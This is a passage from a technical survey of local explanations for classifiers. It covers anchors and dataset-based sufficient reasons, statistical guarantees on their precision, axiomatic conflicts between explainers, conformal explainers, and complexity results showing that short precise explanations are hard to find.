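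Real features are rarely balanced, and an explanation made of common values matches more rows. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from the Adult census data, where boosted trees predict a low income for a 38-year-old farm worker. The anchor has three conditions: at most a high-school education, no capital gains, and a census sampling weight below a certain value. Of roughly 16,000 held-out rows, 1,690 match the anchor, and 1,655 of those have the same predicted label, a precision of 98%. The KL bound puts the true precision above about 97% with 95% confidence, provided that nobody used these rows to choose the anchor.

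An auditor who can query the model could instead invent matching inputs. Testing nine features is then no harder than testing two, but the results apply to the invented distribution rather than to $D$. More sampling did not reduce the resulting error in the example of the applicants whose incomes were all pensions. Real rows come from the right distribution, but there may be too few of them. An auditor who can keep drawing new applicants from $D$ can discard those that don't match, but with nine balanced features only one in 512 matches, so collecting 59 matches takes about 30,000 draws.

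### Sufficient reasons for a table

Logicians have adapted sufficient reasons to this setting by checking only the rows of the table. Cooper and Amgoud call $S$ a weak dataset-based abductive explanation if every row that agrees with $x$ on $S$ has the label $f(x)$. Checking this takes one pass through the table, so for $n$ rows and $d$ features the time is proportional to $nd$ for any classifier, including a black box. The usual deletion procedure finds a subset-minimal explanation in time proportional to $nd^2$. For 30,000 rows and 50 features, that is 75 million comparisons, which a laptop can do quickly.

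These explanations are also short. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, tested a fast search on 35 real datasets. It found explanations with 2.48 features on average, compared with 2.36 for the smallest possible explanations. But they may be short partly because the data is limited. Like adding a constraint, deleting rows can only remove counterexamples, so as the table shrinks, the smallest explanation can get shorter but never longer.

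The loan model, which approves anyone with an income and either low debt or a job, shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the table has four applicants, all with a long credit history:

| Applicant | Income | LowDebt | Job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 2 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 3 | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | approve |

No refused applicant in the table has low debt, so {LowDebt} is a dataset-based explanation for approving applicant 1. But this explanation does not hold for the model, which refuses people with low debt and no income. Applicant 1 is the only applicant in the table with low debt, so the explanation can't be tested on any other row.

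### What is the absence of counterexamples worth?

Suppose that $m$ rows match $S$, not counting $x$, and that none of them is a counterexample. If the rows are independent draws from $D$, this amounts to passing a no-disagreement test with $m$ queries. With confidence $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$\mathrm{prec}(S) \;\ge\; \delta^{1/m} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

At 95% confidence the right-hand side is roughly $1 - 3/m$. When $m = 0$ there is no lower bound on the precision.

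As with queries, this holds only for a set chosen in advance, and the search picked a dataset-based explanation for having no counterexamples in the table. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ candidate sets, so the union bound lowers the guarantee to $(\delta/2^d)^{1/m}$. For a table of 30,000 rows with 20 balanced, independent features, the guaranteed precision at 95% confidence is:

| Features in $S$ | Typical number of matching rows | $S$ chosen in advance | $S$ found by searching the table |
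|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,875 | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 469 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 117 | 0.975 | 0.866 |
| 9 | 59 | 0.950 | 0.751 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.902 | 0.559 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.652 | 0.090 |

So a dataset-based explanation with four features is a strong result on this table, while one with twelve guarantees almost nothing, although neither has a counterexample. Splitting the table works better for the longer explanations. If the search uses one half and the test uses the other, an eight-feature explanation has about 59 fresh matching rows, enough for a guarantee of 0.95 instead of 0.866. (A later section covers the work of Koriche and colleagues, who learn short rules from labelled samples with guarantees on both precision and length.)

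### Explanations that contradict each other

Another defect of dataset-based explanations is that they can contradict each other. Applicant 3 was refused, and the lack of an income is an explanation, since nobody without an income was approved. For a new applicant with low debt and no income, applicant 1's explanation implies approval, while applicant 3's implies refusal.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, examined whether a better choice of explanations could avoid such clashes. They list properties that one would like an explainer to have and call them axioms:

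| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values that $x$ has |
| Validity | No row of the table is a counterexample |
| Success | Every row gets at least one explanation |
| Coherence | No possible input fits explanations for two different labels |
| Irreducibility | Removing any feature would admit a counterexample from the table |
| Completeness | The explainer returns every valid explanation |
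| Monotonicity | Adding rows never removes an explanation |
| Counter-monotonicity | Adding rows never creates an explanation |

Irreducibility and Completeness also have "strong" versions, which refer to all possible inputs instead of the table.

The four applicants prove that no explainer can satisfy Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility together. Applicants 1 and 2 differ only in their debt, so any explanation for applicant 1 must include LowDebt, and an irreducible explanation includes only LowDebt. Applicants 3 and 4 differ only in income, so the only irreducible explanation for applicant 3 is the lack of an income. An explainer that must give applicants 1 and 3 irreducible explanations therefore has to return these two, which together violate Coherence. Completeness also conflicts with Coherence, because it requires the explainer to list both explanations.

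Adding a fifth applicant, with low debt but neither income nor job, exposes two more conflicts. The model rejects this applicant, so {LowDebt} is no longer valid for applicant 1, and an explainer with Success and Irreducibility can't be monotonic. The set that replaces it, {Income, LowDebt}, was reducible before the fifth applicant was added, so the explainer can't be counter-monotonic either. The remaining conflict is between the two strong versions, because an explainer can't list every set that is sufficient over all inputs and also leave out those with unnecessary features. Amgoud and colleagues prove that there are no other minimal conflicts for explainers with Feasibility and Validity.

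They would give up Irreducibility and keep the other two properties, Success because legislators have created a right to an explanation, and Coherence because contradictory explanations must include false ones. Explanations may then contain unnecessary features, and their example shows how many. The dataset describes 101 zoo animals by 16 features. Giving milk is an irreducible explanation for classifying the antelope as a mammal, and having feathers is one for classifying the crow as a bird. These explanations clash because an imaginary animal could have both features. One way to prevent clashes is to allow only "irrefutable" explanations, which are incompatible with every valid explanation for another class, even those the explainer would not return. The antelope's irrefutable explanation contains 14 of the 16 features.

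The other remedy is to fit a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every row and take sufficient reasons from the tree. The antelope's explanation is then just milk, and the crow's is feathers and no milk. These explanations are much easier to read, but the tree's behaviour outside the table is an arbitrary choice, as Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge. In the loan example, a tree that approves anyone with low debt, and anyone with both an income and a job, agrees with all four rows. Its explanations never contradict each other, which removes a visible sign of error, but its explanation for applicant 1's approval is {LowDebt}, which is still false of the real model.

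In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) prove that an explanation is safe from being overturned by future rows only if the table already contains every input that matches it. They build such explanations by merging rows. If the table includes every value of one feature, with all the other features equal and the same label each time, they drop that feature and repeat the process with the shorter rules. The results are true sufficient reasons, and therefore coherent, without any assumption about $D$. But dropping 15 yes/no features takes $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ rows, so with 50 such features and a table of 30,000 rows, every explanation of this kind has at least 36 features.

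### Scoring the explainer instead of the explanation

A table with too few rows to test one explanation may still have enough to test an explainer's explanations on average. Let $S_x$ be the feature set that the explainer returns for $x$. Dasgupta and colleagues define the explainer's global sufficiency as its average precision, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\mathrm{prec}(S_x)]$. To estimate it, they take each row in turn, find the other rows that match its explanation, and compute the share that have the same label. If $N_i$ rows match the explanation of row $i$, including row $i$ itself, and $A_i$ of them have its label, the estimate is

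$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[N_i > 1]\, \frac{A_i - 1}{N_i - 1}.$$

A row whose explanation matches no other row scores zero. The same formula estimates consistency if $N_i$ and $A_i$ count only rows that receive the same explanation.

Their bound on the mean squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{M} - M)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Big)^2.$$

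Here $M$ is the true value, $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that receive the explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ is its coverage. For the consistency measure, $q(\pi) = p(\pi)$. The term $4/n$ bounds the variance, and the sum bounds the bias, which comes from "missing mass", the explanations that the table can't test. An explanation $\pi$ can't be tested if none of the other $n-1$ rows matches it, which has probability $(1-q(\pi))^{n-1}$, at most $e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}$. Untested explanations score zero, so the bias can only lower the estimate.

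The variance term is correct for consistency, but not for sufficiency. The proof assumes that changing one row can move the estimate by at most $4/n$, but for sufficiency, one row can match the explanations of many others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 has every feature, while the rest each have exactly half of a very large number of features, in combinations that almost never repeat. The explainer lists the features that are present, and the model gives every input the same label, so the true value is 1. Each explanation matches only its own input and the input with every feature. A table of 1,000 rows lacks that input with probability 0.37, and the estimate is then 0. If the table has it, the estimate is about 1. The mean squared error is therefore about 0.37, above the formula's limit of 0.14. The bound on the bias is unaffected, so the estimate is still poor when explanations rarely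 match other rows.

For consistency, Dasgupta and colleagues deduce how large the table must be. With $R$ distinct explanations, a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ is guaranteed when

$$n \;\ge\; R \cdot \frac{12}{\epsilon} \ln \frac{3}{\epsilon}.$$

A typical error of 0.1 means $\epsilon = 0.01$, which requires about 6,800 rows per explanation, a very pessimistic figure. Another experiment used decision trees as the models and explained each prediction by the path to its leaf, so the true score is exactly 1 for both measures. On Adult, a tree with 64 leaves needed very few rows for an accurate estimate, while one with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 rows, or about two per leaf, to reach an estimate of 0.9. If all the leaves were equally common, the chance that a row shares its leaf with another would be $1 - e^{-2.1} \approx 0.88$, so missing mass explains nearly all of the shortfall.

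Missing mass matters more for text, where few explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared four ways of highlighting words, using samples of 1,000 reviews:

| Explainer | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
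| All the words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An explanation that highlights every word has a true sufficiency of 1, because only an identical review matches it and that review must get the same label. Its estimated sufficiency is 0.0, however, because no review in the sample matches another. The 0.61 for Anchors similarly averages the precision of anchors that matched other reviews with zeros for those that matched none, so it isn't the anchors' average precision on real reviews. Reporting the share of explanations that matched no other review, alongside the average for the rest, would keep untested explanations from lowering the average.

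SHAP, which gives each feature a number, has the same problem. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that its consistency is exactly 1, but the estimate on the Adult dataset was 0.02 because hardly any two people had identical numbers. Rounding them to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95. But the rounded version is a different explainer, so its score doesn't guarantee the original's consistency.

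### Explanations that never repeat

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid these zeros in general, by constructing two explainers that look the same on finite samples. Take an infinite set of inputs, half with each label, where each individual input has probability zero. One explainer gives every input its own explanation, which applies to no other input, so its sufficiency is 1. The other sorts the inputs into pairs with opposite labels and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its sufficiency is 0.5. A finite sample almost surely contains no complete pair, so the auditor sees no repeated explanations with either explainer.

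Yes/no features allow only finitely many inputs, so a large enough sample would contain two identical rows. With 50 features and all inputs equally likely, the auditor would need about 47 million rows to expect one such pair.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study the corresponding problem for numerical features. A company publishes each decision with an explanation, and sceptical users pool the decisions and explanations they have received. An explanation consists of a region around $x$ and a simple classifier meant to agree with the model there. For an anchor, the region is a box, the simple classifier always predicts $f(x)$, and the rate of disagreement is the precision error. The users want to know what share of explanations have an error above some limit $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average error, which can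 be the same for a few terrible explanations as for many mediocre ones. An average precision of 0.95, for example, may mean 0.95 for everybody, or 1 for nine people in ten and 0.5 for the tenth.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that users need more data points as the smallest coverage of any explanation shrinks, because checking an explanation requires seeing several points inside its region. Since regions are often exponentially small in high dimensions, they conclude that users who pool their decisions can never audit the explanations. This is persuasive for typical high-dimensional models but too sweeping for tables like Adult, where the three-condition anchor covered a tenth of the rows. The result also assumes that the users cannot query the model. An auditor who can query it can generate points inside any region, although these may not follow $D$.

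### Conformal explainers

It is possible to guarantee an explainer's success rate without many matching rows, if the guarantee covers explanations as a group. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, do this with conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. They start from any method that gives each pixel an importance score, and keep the pixels whose score reaches a cut-off. The cut-off comes from a calibration set of images:

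1. For each calibration image, find the highest cut-off at which the classifier still predicts the original class when all the other pixels are set to a fixed baseline value.
2. Choose a common cut-off that is no higher than the individual cut-offs of about 95% of the calibration images.
3. For a new image, keep every pixel whose score reaches the common cut-off.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its cut-off is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the chance that it falls below the common cut-off is at most 5%. This bound requires no assumptions about the classifier or the quality of the importance scores.

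The 95% is an average over images and calibration sets. If one image in ten shows a cat, the method could succeed on every image without a cat and fail on half of the cat images, and the guarantee would still hold. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the explanation for a particular cat image is sufficient. It also isn't a precision of 0.95 as used so far, because precision lets the free features vary over $D$, while this method replaces them only with the baseline.

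The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the selected pixels preserve the class, which is what a user wants. The common cut-off is usually lower than the image's own, so the explanation contains the pixels that preserved the class plus some others. Adding pixels can change the prediction, just as adding a feature can lower precision. This probably explains why some results fell short of the target. With importance scores from FastSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, and a confidence level of 95%, the selected pixels preserved the class in only 85% of test images on one dataset and 87% to 98% on the other five. When the method kept or removed whole patches of similar pixels, the range was 90.5% to 97%. The shortfalls on the larger test sets are too big to be due to chance.

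The length of the explanations isn't guaranteed. With patches, the FastSHAP explanations covered 24% of the image on average for a dataset of ten kinds of animal, but 95% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. With KernelSHAP, another approximation to SHAP, the explanations covered at least 94% of the image on all six datasets.

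## Why is the shortest explanation hard to find?

Adding a feature to an explanation can lower its precision, which makes short explanations harder to find. In the loan model, consider an applicant with low debt and a job but no income, whom the model refuses. With all inputs weighted equally, the model refuses 10 of the 16 possible applicants, so the empty explanation has precision 0.625. {LowDebt} has a precision of only 0.5, because low debt makes approval more likely. Half of the applicants with low debt have an income and get the loan. {Income}, which here means having no income, has precision 1.

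Sufficient reasons don't have this problem. If every input that matches $S$ gets the same label, adding a feature to $S$ only rules out some of those inputs, and the rest keep their label. So if a sufficient reason $S$ contains a much smaller one, $S'$, every set between them is also a sufficient reason, including one with just one feature fewer than $S$. A procedure that deletes one feature at a time therefore always reaches a subset-minimal set. When $\tau$ is below 1, the sets in between may fall short of the threshold, and the procedure can stop too early.

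### Getting stuck

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features. The classifier returns "yes" unless exactly one feature is missing, and the instance has all three. The full list of features has precision 1, the empty list has precision 5/8, and any list of one or two features has precision 1/2. At a threshold of 5/8, deleting any one feature from the full list makes the precision too low, but deleting all three does not.

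That threshold is too low to be of practical interest, but the same pattern causes trouble at high thresholds when there are more features. If $k$ features are free, exactly $k$ of the $2^k$ matching inputs have one feature missing, so the precision is $1 - k/2^k$. With ten features in total:

| Features in $S$ | Free features $k$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.625 |
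| 5 | 5 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.969 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.990 |

At $\tau = 0.95$, the deletion procedure returns all ten features, even though none are needed. The full list is not subset-minimal, only "locally minimal", meaning it qualifies but removing any single feature would disqualify it. Choosing the least harmful deletion at each step doesn't help here, since all ten deletions are equally harmful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this greedy method can fail for local explanations in general.

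A procedure that tries to delete each feature only once, like the version that Izza and colleagues describe, may not even reach a locally minimal set. Suppose it tries Income first for the refused applicant at $\tau = 0.6$. The remaining set {LowDebt, Job, History} has precision 0.5, so the procedure keeps Income. It then deletes the other three features and returns {Income}. But Income could now be deleted too, because the empty set has precision 0.625. Arenas and colleagues avoid this problem by making repeated passes until no feature can be deleted.

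Even a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest. In one decision tree from Izza and colleagues, with a precision threshold of 0.7, feature 3 alone has precision 0.7 and features 1 and 2 together have 0.75, but neither feature 1 nor feature 2 is enough alone. The procedure ends with {1, 2} if it tries to delete feature 3 first, and with {3} if it tries feature 3 last.

In practice, locally minimal explanations seem to be only slightly longer than the smallest ones. In the comparison on eight decision trees described earlier, they were at most 0.2 features longer on average. On the texture data they were slightly shorter, which is impossible if both kinds meet the 0.90 precision threshold on the same instances. The procedure that found the locally minimal explanations estimated precision from samples, so a few of them probably fell just short of the threshold.

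### Two ways to make deletion reliable

The loan model is monotone, meaning that gaining a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. In a monotone model with yes/no features, each value of $x$ either supports the decision or counts against it. Deleting a feature that counts against the decision never lowers the precision, so a qualifying set still qualifies without it. Once only supporting features remain, deleting one never raises the precision, so any set between two qualifying sets also qualifies, just as at $\tau = 1$. Arenas and colleagues prove that repeated deletion quickly finds a subset-minimal explanation for any class of monotone models whose matching approvals can be counted quickly.

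The alternative is to change the definition. Izza and colleagues propose a limit on the probability that an input matches $S$ and also gets a different label:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big[\, f(z) \ne f(x) \text{ and } z_S = x_S \,\big].$$

Adding a feature can never increase this probability, so deletion works again. But the probability equals the coverage times the precision error, so an explanation can pass just because it rarely applies. Under the uniform distribution, the values of any five yes/no features match 1 in 32 inputs, so they pass a limit of 0.05 even if the model gives nearly all the matching inputs a different label.

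### Counting and searching

For a neural network, the shortest explanation is hard to find because there are $2^d$ feature sets to choose from, and checking even one of them exactly may require counting labels over an enormous number of matching inputs.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. The class PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all inputs make a formula true.

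Finding a short explanation requires searching through sets of features, and checking each set is itself a majority question. Such problems belong to the class NP^PP, which also includes some kinds of planning under uncertainty. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features has precision $\tau$ is as hard as any problem in this class, for every $\tau$ from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Their proof is for logical circuits, but it also applies to neural networks because a network can simulate a circuit. At $\tau = 1$, a single counterexample rules out a set, so no counting is needed. But Koriche and colleagues note in their survey of these results that even then, the problem for both neural networks and random forests is hard for a class above NP.

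Sampling removes most of the difficulty of counting, but we still have to search over sets. Suppose we want a "yes" if some set of $k$ features reaches precision $\tau$ and a "no" if none reaches $\tau - \gamma$, and accept either answer in between. Wäldchen and colleagues show that $\lceil 2\ln 3/\gamma^2 \rceil$ samples are enough to judge one set correctly with probability at least two thirds. For $\gamma = 0.05$ that is 879 samples, and a larger sample makes errors rarer.

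We also can't list all the candidates and pick the shortest, because there can be too many. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports a decision tree whose label for one handwritten digit has 482,185,073,664 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, some of them very dissimilar.

### A logic puzzle inside a classifier

Wäldchen and colleagues also prove that the search is hard even if we accept an explanation much longer than the shortest. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in a classifier so that finding a short explanation requires solving the puzzle.

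The puzzle is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula, is there a way to set its variables to true or false that makes the whole formula true? SAT is NP-hard. Take a formula with 20 variables and build a classifier as follows:

1. Replace each variable with a block of nine new yes/no features. The variable counts as true only if all nine are present. This uses 180 features.
2. Add 10,005 further features.
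3. Return "yes" if the formula is true, or if all 10,005 extra features are present.

The instance $x$ has every feature, so its label is "yes" whatever the formula is. Under the uniform distribution, if an explanation fixes all nine features in a block, the block's variable is true. If it leaves all nine free, they are all present with probability only 1/512, so the variable is almost certainly false. Choosing which blocks to fix therefore amounts to choosing a truth value for each variable. For the formula "A or B, but not both", an explanation that fixes block A and leaves block B free has a precision of at least 511/512.

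If the formula has a solution, fixing the blocks of the variables that are true in that solution gives an explanation with at most 180 features. This explanation can fail only if a variable that should be false comes out true, so its precision is at least $1 - 20/512 \approx 0.96$. If the formula has no solution, a "yes" can come only from the extra features. Any explanation with 10,000 features or fewer leaves at least five of the extra features free, so its precision is at most $1/32 \approx 0.03$.

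An algorithm that returned an explanation 50 times longer than necessary would still tell the two cases apart, and so would solve the puzzle. We can rule out algorithms with weaker guarantees by adding more extra features. Listing all $d$ features is at most $d$ times too long. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha > 0$, even with the gap $\gamma$ that makes sampling possible. A fast algorithm therefore cannot guarantee much better than listing every feature.

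### Decision trees are hard too

For a decision tree, a program can compute an explanation's precision exactly by summing over the tree's paths, so the only remaining difficulty is searching for the smallest explanation. Arenas and colleagues prove that this search is still NP-hard at every fixed precision threshold above 0.

Arenas and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation for every tree, instance and threshold. This is more surprising, because simple deletion finds one quickly at $\tau = 1$. The proof relies on the related problem of deciding whether a given feature set has a smaller subset with at least the same precision. To show that this problem is hard, they start from a formula made of many small clauses and build a tree whose precision equals the expected share of true clauses. Solving the problem for such trees is as hard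 as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another, a classic NP-hard problem. The proof treats the threshold as part of the input, so it leaves open whether finding a subset-minimal explanation is also hard at one fixed threshold, such as 0.95.

They also left open how well a fast algorithm could approximate the smallest explanation. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that the answer is about as bad as for circuits. For any $\epsilon > 0$, no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish between these two cases for a tree with $d$ features:

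- some set of at most $d^{\epsilon}$ features has precision at least $1 - \epsilon$;
- no set of fewer than $d - d^{\epsilon}$ features has precision $\epsilon$.

With 10,000 features and $\epsilon = 0.25$, either ten features give a precision of 0.75, or even 9,989 features don't give 0.25. (The theorem is about how running time grows, so it doesn't prove that any particular tree of this size is hard.)

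The SAT construction doesn't work directly for trees, because it is easy to check whether a tree ever returns "yes" by looking for a leaf with that label. Kozachinskiy starts instead from a puzzle in which every clause must contain exactly one true variable. In the first tree he builds from it, precision differs only slightly between solvable and unsolvable puzzles. He widens the difference by running many independent copies of the tree and returning "yes" if enough of them do. The copies make the combined tree very large, so the result needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

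### One row of data

Finding a short explanation can be hard even when the dataset is so small that computing precision takes only a few queries. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves this for neural networks and tree ensembles. When $D$ is an empirical distribution, finding a subset-minimal explanation of one decision is NP-hard. For the smallest explanation, the paper rules out any fast algorithm with a bounded approximation factor, even if the dataset has only one row. ("Bounded" must mean that the factor doesn't grow with the number of features, $d$, because an explanation that lists all $d$ is at most $d$ times as long as the smallest.) The corresponding problems for global explanations are much easier, as a later section explains.

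A single row can make the search this hard only if the free features take their values from that row whether or not it matches $x$ on $S$. The model then labels an input that combines the values of $x$ on $S$ with the row's values on the free features. If the row had to match $x$ on $S$, every set on which it matched would have the same precision, so there would be nothing to search for.

The mixtures can encode the problem of finding a solution to a Boolean formula. Suppose that $x$ has every feature and the row has none. Each set $S$ then gives a different mixture, the input with exactly the features in $S$, so there are $2^d$ mixtures. If the network returns "yes" when the formula is true or when every feature is present, the only explanations shorter than the full list are solutions of the formula. Adding features that the formula doesn't use can make the full list any number of times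 longer than a solution.

With black-box access, the search can be infeasible even if P = NP. If the network outputs "yes" only for the full list of features and one unknown combination of them, an auditor may have to try nearly all $2^d$ combinations to find the unknown one.

### Linear models

Linear models are an exception. Such a model gives points for each feature and approves an applicant whose total is high enough. Suppose that five yes/no features are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points, that approval takes 8 points, and that the applicant has all five. With all inputs weighted equally, the best explanation of each size is:

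| Size | Points of the features in $S$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 |

The best set always consists of the features worth the most points. Fixing the 4-point feature and leaving the 3-point feature free gives the applicant the same total as the reverse if the free feature turns out to be present, and one point more if it is absent. Fixing the more valuable feature is therefore never worse, so a search has to consider only $d+1$ sets instead of $2^d$.

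The remaining step is to compute the precision of the feature sets. The counting tables used for naive Bayes classifiers become huge when the points need many digits. Sampling avoids the tables, but it can't determine whether a set qualifies when its precision is exactly at the threshold. For example, the two-feature set has a precision of exactly 0.875, so it qualifies at $\tau = 0.875$, but no finite sample can rule out a slightly lower precision, which would make the shortest explanation three features long.

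*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* avoids this problem by relaxing the threshold. Its algorithm may return the smallest explanation for any threshold within $\epsilon$ of the one requested. In the example, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, either two or three features would be correct, because two are the fewest that reach a threshold of 0.87 and three are the fewest that reach 0.88. The algorithm draws the threshold at random from the permitted range, so it is unlikely to fall extremely close to any of the $d+1$ precisions, and a large enough sample is sufficient to determine which sets reach it. With high probability, the result is the smallest explanation for the drawn threshold, although its precision may be up to $\epsilon$ lower than the user requested.

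Koriche and colleagues call this the main positive result so far for explanations of this kind. It covers only yes/no features, and the paper leaves improving practical efficiency on models with many features to future work. The result also suggests that linear models may be easier to explain than decision trees, although people usually regard trees as the easiest models to interpret.

### What this means for everyday models

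These hardness results all concern the worst case. The classifier in the SAT proof has 10,005 features that matter only when all are present, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their result doesn't make the task impossible in practice, because people regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems. The solver that Izza and colleagues ran on decision trees, for example, took only seconds. Arenas and colleagues likewise translate the problem into a formula for SAT solvers, which are often fast on formulas that arise in practice.

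They also show that the shortest explanation is easy to find when every branch of a tree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. A program can then work upwards from the leaves and record the best precision for each explanation size and each choice of which shared features to fix. With $c$ shared features, there are at most $2^c$ such choices. In the loan tree, each feature appears only once, so no branch shares any. The search is harder in a large tree that tests the same feature in many places.

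The size limit $k$ also affects how hard the search is. With 50 features and a limit of four, there are 251,176 possible sets, and a program that can compute precision quickly can try them all. Choosing ten pixels from a 784-pixel image gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ sets. Koriche and colleagues cite a result that, for neural networks, the exponent of $d$ in the running time probably has to grow with $k$, even when the network is monotone and $\tau = 1$.

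Unless P = NP, the hardness results rule out a fast method that finds the shortest explanation, or one close to it, for every model and every instance. A fast method with a guarantee therefore has to restrict the models, loosen the requirements or allow some failures. The next section describes black-box methods that do this. A heuristic can still return a short explanation, and anyone can check its precision on fresh samples. But a long explanation from a heuristic is no evidence that the decision needs a long one, as the anchors for the letters tree showed.

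## Which black-box methods guarantee that an explanation is both short and precise?

It is easy to guarantee that an explanation is short, by choosing any $k$ features, or that it is precise, by including every feature, which gives precision 1. The hardness results above apply to guaranteeing both, so a method that does so has to sacrifice some other property.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, guarantee a short and precise explanation for all but a small share of instances. Koriche and colleagues (2024, 2026) instead fix the length at $k$ and approximate the black box with a simple model. The error of this approximation limits the error of the explanation. The simple model is an IF-THEN rule in the 2024 method and a weighted sum of a few features in the 2026 method.

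| | Implicit decision tree | Short rule | Sparse linear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Blanc and colleagues | Koriche and colleagues, 2024 | Koriche and colleagues, 2026 |
| Distribution $D$ | Uniform | Any | Centred on $x$, with adjustable spread |
| Access to $f$ | Queries | Labelled samples from $D$ | Queries near $x$ |
| Length | Depends on the model's average complexity | At most $k$ | At most $k$ |
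| Precision | At least $\tau$ | Depends on how well a rule fits $f$ | Depends on how well a weighted sum fits $f$ |
| Guarantee holds for | Most $x$ | The average over $x$, but the proof has a gap | Every $x$ |
| Cost | Polynomial, with very large exponents | Thousands of samples and a constraint solver | Millions of samples in theory, thousands in practice |

### Reading explanations off a tree

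Blanc and colleagues call a sufficient reason a certificate. If $C(f,x)$ is the size of the smallest certificate for $x$, the average certificate complexity of the model is

$$\bar C(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[C(f,x)\big],$$

where $x$ is uniformly random. In the loan model, which approves anyone with an income and either low debt or a job, half of the possible applicants have no income, and that fact alone explains the refusal. All the others need two features, so the average is 1.5.

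The user chooses a precision threshold $\tau$ and a share $\eta$ of instances on which the method may fail. For at least $1-\eta$ of instances, the method returns a feature set that has precision at least $\tau$ and size at most polynomial in $\bar C(f)$, $1/(1-\tau)$ and $1/\eta$. The number of queries is polynomial in these quantities and the number of features $d$. The features must be binary and $D$ must be uniform, but $f$ can be any classifier.

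The method explains an input $x$ by the features on its path through a decision tree. Suppose that a tree $T$ agrees with $f$ on all but 0.25% of inputs. The inputs that match $x$ on the path's features are exactly those in the same leaf, so if $T$ labels $x$ correctly, the precision error is the share of that leaf on which $T$ and $f$ disagree. Leaves where this share is above 5% can hold at most $0.0025/0.05 = 5\%$ of all inputs, or the total disagreement would exceed 0.25%. $T$ also mislabels up to 0.25% of inputs. The remaining inputs, at least 94.75% of the total, get an explanation with a precision of at least 0.95.

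This argument works only if a single tree covers all instances, so that every input belongs to exactly one leaf. The single tree also prevents the contradictions that affect explanations from small tables. No input can fit explanations for two different labels if both have a precision above 0.5.

An accurate tree may be far too large to build, since a tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. But explaining $x$ requires only the 20 features on its path, so the method computes only that path. Blanc and colleagues call this learning the tree implicitly.

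To choose the next feature, the method estimates noise sensitivity, which is the probability that a random input changes label when each feature is redrawn with some small probability. It picks the feature whose value, once known, would lower noise sensitivity the most on average. For the loan model, with a redrawing probability of 0.2, the noise sensitivity is 0.118. Knowing Income lowers it to 0.048, knowing LowDebt or Job lowers it to 0.098, and knowing History doesn't change it, so Income becomes the first feature in the tree. The method then fixes Income to its value in $x$ and repeats the calculation for the remaining features until the path reaches a preset depth.

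The search in Anchors adds whichever feature raises precision most, and Blanc and colleagues show that this can lead it to choose irrelevant features first. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, and the model ignores everything else. Knowing either feature alone leaves the precision at 0.5, the same as knowing an irrelevant one, so a greedy search may add every irrelevant feature before it finds the pair. Noise sensitivity distinguishes the two kinds of feature, because at the same redrawing probability it falls from 0.18 to 0.10 when one of the pair is known and stays at 0.18 when an irrelevant feature is known.

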